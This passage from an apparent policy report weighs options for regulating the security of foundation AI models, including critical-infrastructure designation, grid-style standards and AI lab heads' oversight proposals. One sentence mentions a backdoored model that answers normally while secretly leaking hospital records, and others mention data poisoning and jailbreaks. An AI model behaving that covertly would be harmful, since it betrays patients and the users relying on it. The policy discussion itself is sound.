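Under the first option, Congress would create a new institute in the Department of Commerce. Companies would register their high-risk models and send the institute quarterly risk reports. The institute would sort the models by risk, approve the companies' security plans, inspect the companies and try to break in. It could fine a company or suspend its operations. The second option would extend the federal government's existing scheme for approving cloud services, so that companies would need authorisation to sell AI to federal agencies. Under the third, an industry consortium would certify companies that passed an outside audit and list them in a public register. The fourth would keep self-regulation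 but add more government help, such as intelligence about attackers.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Success in keeping the burden low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

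These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and three of the four options don't yet exist for AI. The ranking is still plausible, because a provider that could ignore a rule with little consequence would have roughly the same incentives it has now, which are probably too weak.

The second option might protect more people than its medium rating implies. If a provider served federal agencies and private clinics from the same servers, the clinics would also get the better protection. But the provider could instead run a separate, well-guarded copy of the model for the government and leave protection for its other clients unchanged.

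The power industry drafts the grid's security rules, as it would in a consortium, but the government makes them binding. This combination doesn't match any of RAND's three regimes. It could suit foundation models, since much of the relevant expertise is inside the leading providers.

### The proposal to designate AI as critical infrastructure

The United States designates 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, water and financial services. In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the president add AI. Its definition of the sector covers model developers, the data centres and chips that models run on, and the platforms that deliver models to customers.

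It tests the case against four criteria from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that helps protect these sectors:

- The sector must be a collection of assets or systems with a common function. This is only partly true of AI as the proposal defines it. A chip factory and a model provider have different weaknesses, and some data centres already belong to the information technology sector. A sector limited to widely used base models and the servers that run them would be more coherent.

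- Disruption must be debilitating for the country's security, economy, or public health or safety. The evidence here is thin. The 19 days without Fable 5 did modest damage, and nobody has seen what would happen if several leading models failed together. The criterion could well be met in a few years if dependence continues to grow.

- Existing rules must leave sector-wide risks badly managed. Base models have a good claim on this one, because no federal law sets a security level for them, and state laws mostly let companies choose their own.

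- The sector must benefit from coordination. This is also likely, given how little a provider gains by sharing what it learns about attacks.

Supporters of designating AI a critical sector have to explain why the president turned down two earlier candidates, space systems and the bioeconomy, in 2024. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that existing agencies already covered those two, whereas AI has no such regulator and faces unusual threats such as data poisoning. But by the group's own account, officials also said that space was too embedded in other sectors to stand alone. That objection applies at least as strongly to AI, because the case for designating it rests on how many other sectors use it.

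Another problem is that the legal definition of critical infrastructure refers to systems whose "incapacity or destruction" would be debilitating. An outage clearly fits, but a backdoored model that answers normally while leaking hospital records is neither incapacitated nor destroyed, even though it may do more harm than an outage.

### What designation would and would not compel

Designating AI as critical infrastructure would give it a lead agency, a place in the national risk plan, and a process for identifying its most important companies. The government could share intelligence about attackers. Companies could get help, often free, such as security software and incident response, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*.

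If AI were designated a critical sector, the main legal requirement would be reporting. A 2022 law requires covered companies in critical sectors to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. Some providers may already fall under this law through the information technology sector, so the designation might change less than it seems to.

Designation would not by itself require a provider to encrypt its weights, screen its training data or let in an inspector. The lead agency would develop standards with the industry, but making them binding would usually require another law. Americans for Responsible Innovation implicitly accepts this by separately asking Congress to let the government set security baselines.

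Electricity and water show that officially designating a sector as critical does little to determine its security rules. Both sectors have the designation, but only electricity has detailed, enforceable rules, because Congress passed a law for the grid in 2005 and no comparable law exists for water. A country could likewise regulate foundation models without designating them as critical, or designate them and leave their security almost unchanged.

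The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, thinks the category of critical infrastructure is too broad and badly run to base regulation on. The category includes perfume, casinos and 2.1 million office buildings and shops. By the centre's reading of CISA's figures, three of the 16 sectors account for over half of the American economy. The centre says the government built the system to share information after the attacks of September 2001, and that a broad category makes sense for that purpose. But it argues that if Congress attached rules to the category, officials would not know what to prioritise, companies would not know whether the rules applied to them, and a law meant for power stations might cover driverless taxis.

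The article is about regulating AI used inside critical sectors, not about adding AI as a sector. The objection is still strong against attaching security duties to everything from chips to chatbots, but it is much weaker against a law that, like the grid's standards, narrowly defines what it covers. The Mercatus Center itself suggests a shorter list of systemically important infrastructure, based on a 2020 proposal from a congressional commission. A model provider that thousands of businesses depend on could reasonably be on that list.

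Former officials expect designation to be slow. Matt Hayden, who worked on infrastructure security at the Department of Homeland Security, predicted that agencies would fight over which should lead, as happened with space. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants CISA to lead, since it already manages eight sectors. Bob Kolasky, once head of CISA's risk centre, thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic will eventually be designated, but told CyberScoop that the existing sectors are "all over the place" in how they function. A programme called ANCHOR-CI, which began in July 2026, may offer a shortcut because it lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors.

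### What the government has done since

The president does not appear to have designated AI as a critical infrastructure sector by early December 2026, and federal policy has mostly moved in other directions. In November, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that a new White House group on AI did not include CISA. Experts warned that the group might struggle to work with infrastructure companies without it. Later that month, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) announced a coordinated programme that includes modernising federal systems, but this is not the same as creating a new sector.

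CISA is putting less emphasis on sectors. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that its acting director, Nick Andersen, said the agency was focusing on the "crown jewels", the specific systems whose disruption would do the most damage. CyberScoop's *CISA official advises agencies not to get too hung up* reports that he also told agencies not to stick rigidly to the official lead for each sector. This approach is closer to the Mercatus Center's advice than to creating a broad new AI sector.

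Binding federal rules look even less likely. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the 2023 national cyber strategy supported mandatory standards for critical infrastructure and more liability for software makers, while the March 2026 strategy avoids discussing new regulation. An executive order in June set up a framework for cooperation with developers of advanced AI, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes the framework as voluntary.

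### How well the grid's system would fit base models

Grid security rules take years to come into force, which would be a problem for foundation models. FERC ordered NERC to write a supplier standard in July 2016, and utilities had to comply from October 2020. In January 2023 FERC asked for a standard on detecting intruders already inside a network, and the first compliance deadline is in late 2028. Such delays are tolerable for the grid because electrical transformers last for decades. Qwen's rise among open language models took only about two years, so a rule that took four years would have applied to the wrong providers for much of the time it was in force.

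Some of this is avoidable. A law could set a lasting aim, such as making it too expensive for a criminal group to steal or alter a widely used model, and leave the methods to a technical body that could revise them every few months. Much of ordinary security also changes slowly, and limiting who can access a model's weights will still be sensible when today's models are obsolete.

The lack of agreed measures is harder to overcome. Grid regulators can require a company to install an update because the update exists and normally fixes the flaw. Nobody has an equally dependable fix for a jailbreak or a test that finds every backdoor, and repairing a model may mean retraining it, which could take much longer than 35 days. Regulators could use RAND's security levels to set definite requirements for protecting model weights from theft. For poisoned data and hostile inputs, they could currently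 require only reasonable effort, including a plan for withdrawing a bad model. More detailed rules would risk repeating the grid's paperwork problem without requiring controls that are proven to work.

Power grids are also fixed in place, while a model provider can serve American customers from servers almost anywhere. NERC's standards work across the United States, much of Canada and a small part of Mexico because the countries share wires and their authorities cooperate. A regulator could make market access conditional on an inspection, as the EU can with the AI Act, but it would need other governments' cooperation to inspect a foreign data centre.

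Regulators have even less control over models with open weights. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had reached frontier-level performance with weights that anyone could download. American regulators could test such a model and warn people about its flaws. They could also restrict its use by banks or federal agencies, much as FERC holds utilities responsible for the equipment they choose. But they could not audit how its developer protected the training data, or withdraw copies of the model. A standard for providers would therefore work best for hosted models from companies that want to sell in the regulated market.

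### What the heads of the laboratories want

In the summer of 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each proposed oversight that would have outsiders test the most advanced models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). They disagreed about who should make the final decision.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic compares models to aircraft and calls for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A qualified third party would have to test models, and the agency could block or reverse a release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. Companies would also have to meet strong security standards for their model weights and report incidents promptly.

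Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a body like FINRA, which the American securities industry funds and a federal commission oversees. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposes that laboratories at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them to enter the American market, including foreign and open models. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have it running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

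Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an American-led international forum that would set standards, analyse risks and give countries and companies that followed the rules access to AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Axios likens it to the International Atomic Energy Agency. For the United States, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes building on the state laws and making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the main federal institution. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not stop a release.

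Hassabis's proposal most resembles the grid's system, since both let an industry-funded body do the technical work under a federal regulator. Amodei's has more force from the start. It also puts the most emphasis on the security of weights, whereas Hassabis's would encourage laboratories to adopt practices such as internal cybersecurity and staff vetting.

None of the three plans is designed for the problem of shared dependence. They focus on how people could misuse a very capable model, and Amodei would allow releases to be blocked only for the four dangers he names. A cheap, older model could be running in thousands of clinics and fall outside all three plans because it is no longer at the frontier. A body set up to test frontier models could also take on this work, but only if it were assigned the job.

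A utility that faces a fine knows which standard it has broken and who will hear its appeal. Any settled process would be an improvement on the order that took Fable 5 offline. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed afterwards that the government was willing to stop a model but had no clear answer on who should decide or what evidence should be enough.

The companies' enthusiasm for regulation is also a reason for caution. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams that certification would require, and Axios reports that critics fear the rules could entrench the three companies. The extra $30.6 million a year in the worked model of security spending is 0.3% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, but 31% for one that takes in $100 million.

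This danger is greater for AI than for the grid. Most utilities don't compete for each other's customers, so they can't drive out rivals by helping to write strict rules. They are more likely to write rules that are too weak, as with "reasonable business judgment". Model providers could be tempted to do both, by going easy on weaknesses they all share and being strict about things that only open-weight developers or start-ups find difficult.

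Government enforcement doesn't remove the problem if the regulator relies on the companies for its expertise. The FAA, which Amodei uses as his model, let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that governments accept the companies' offer to help set standards but add public officials and civil society to the process. The banks, hospitals and software firms that depend on base models should also have votes on the standards for those models, because they would bear much of the loss from a weak standard and much of the cost of an excessive one. Small providers could have lighter duties until enough products relied on their models, much as low-impact equipment on the grid is subject to lighter rules. The regulator would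 need to count all the products that shared a model.
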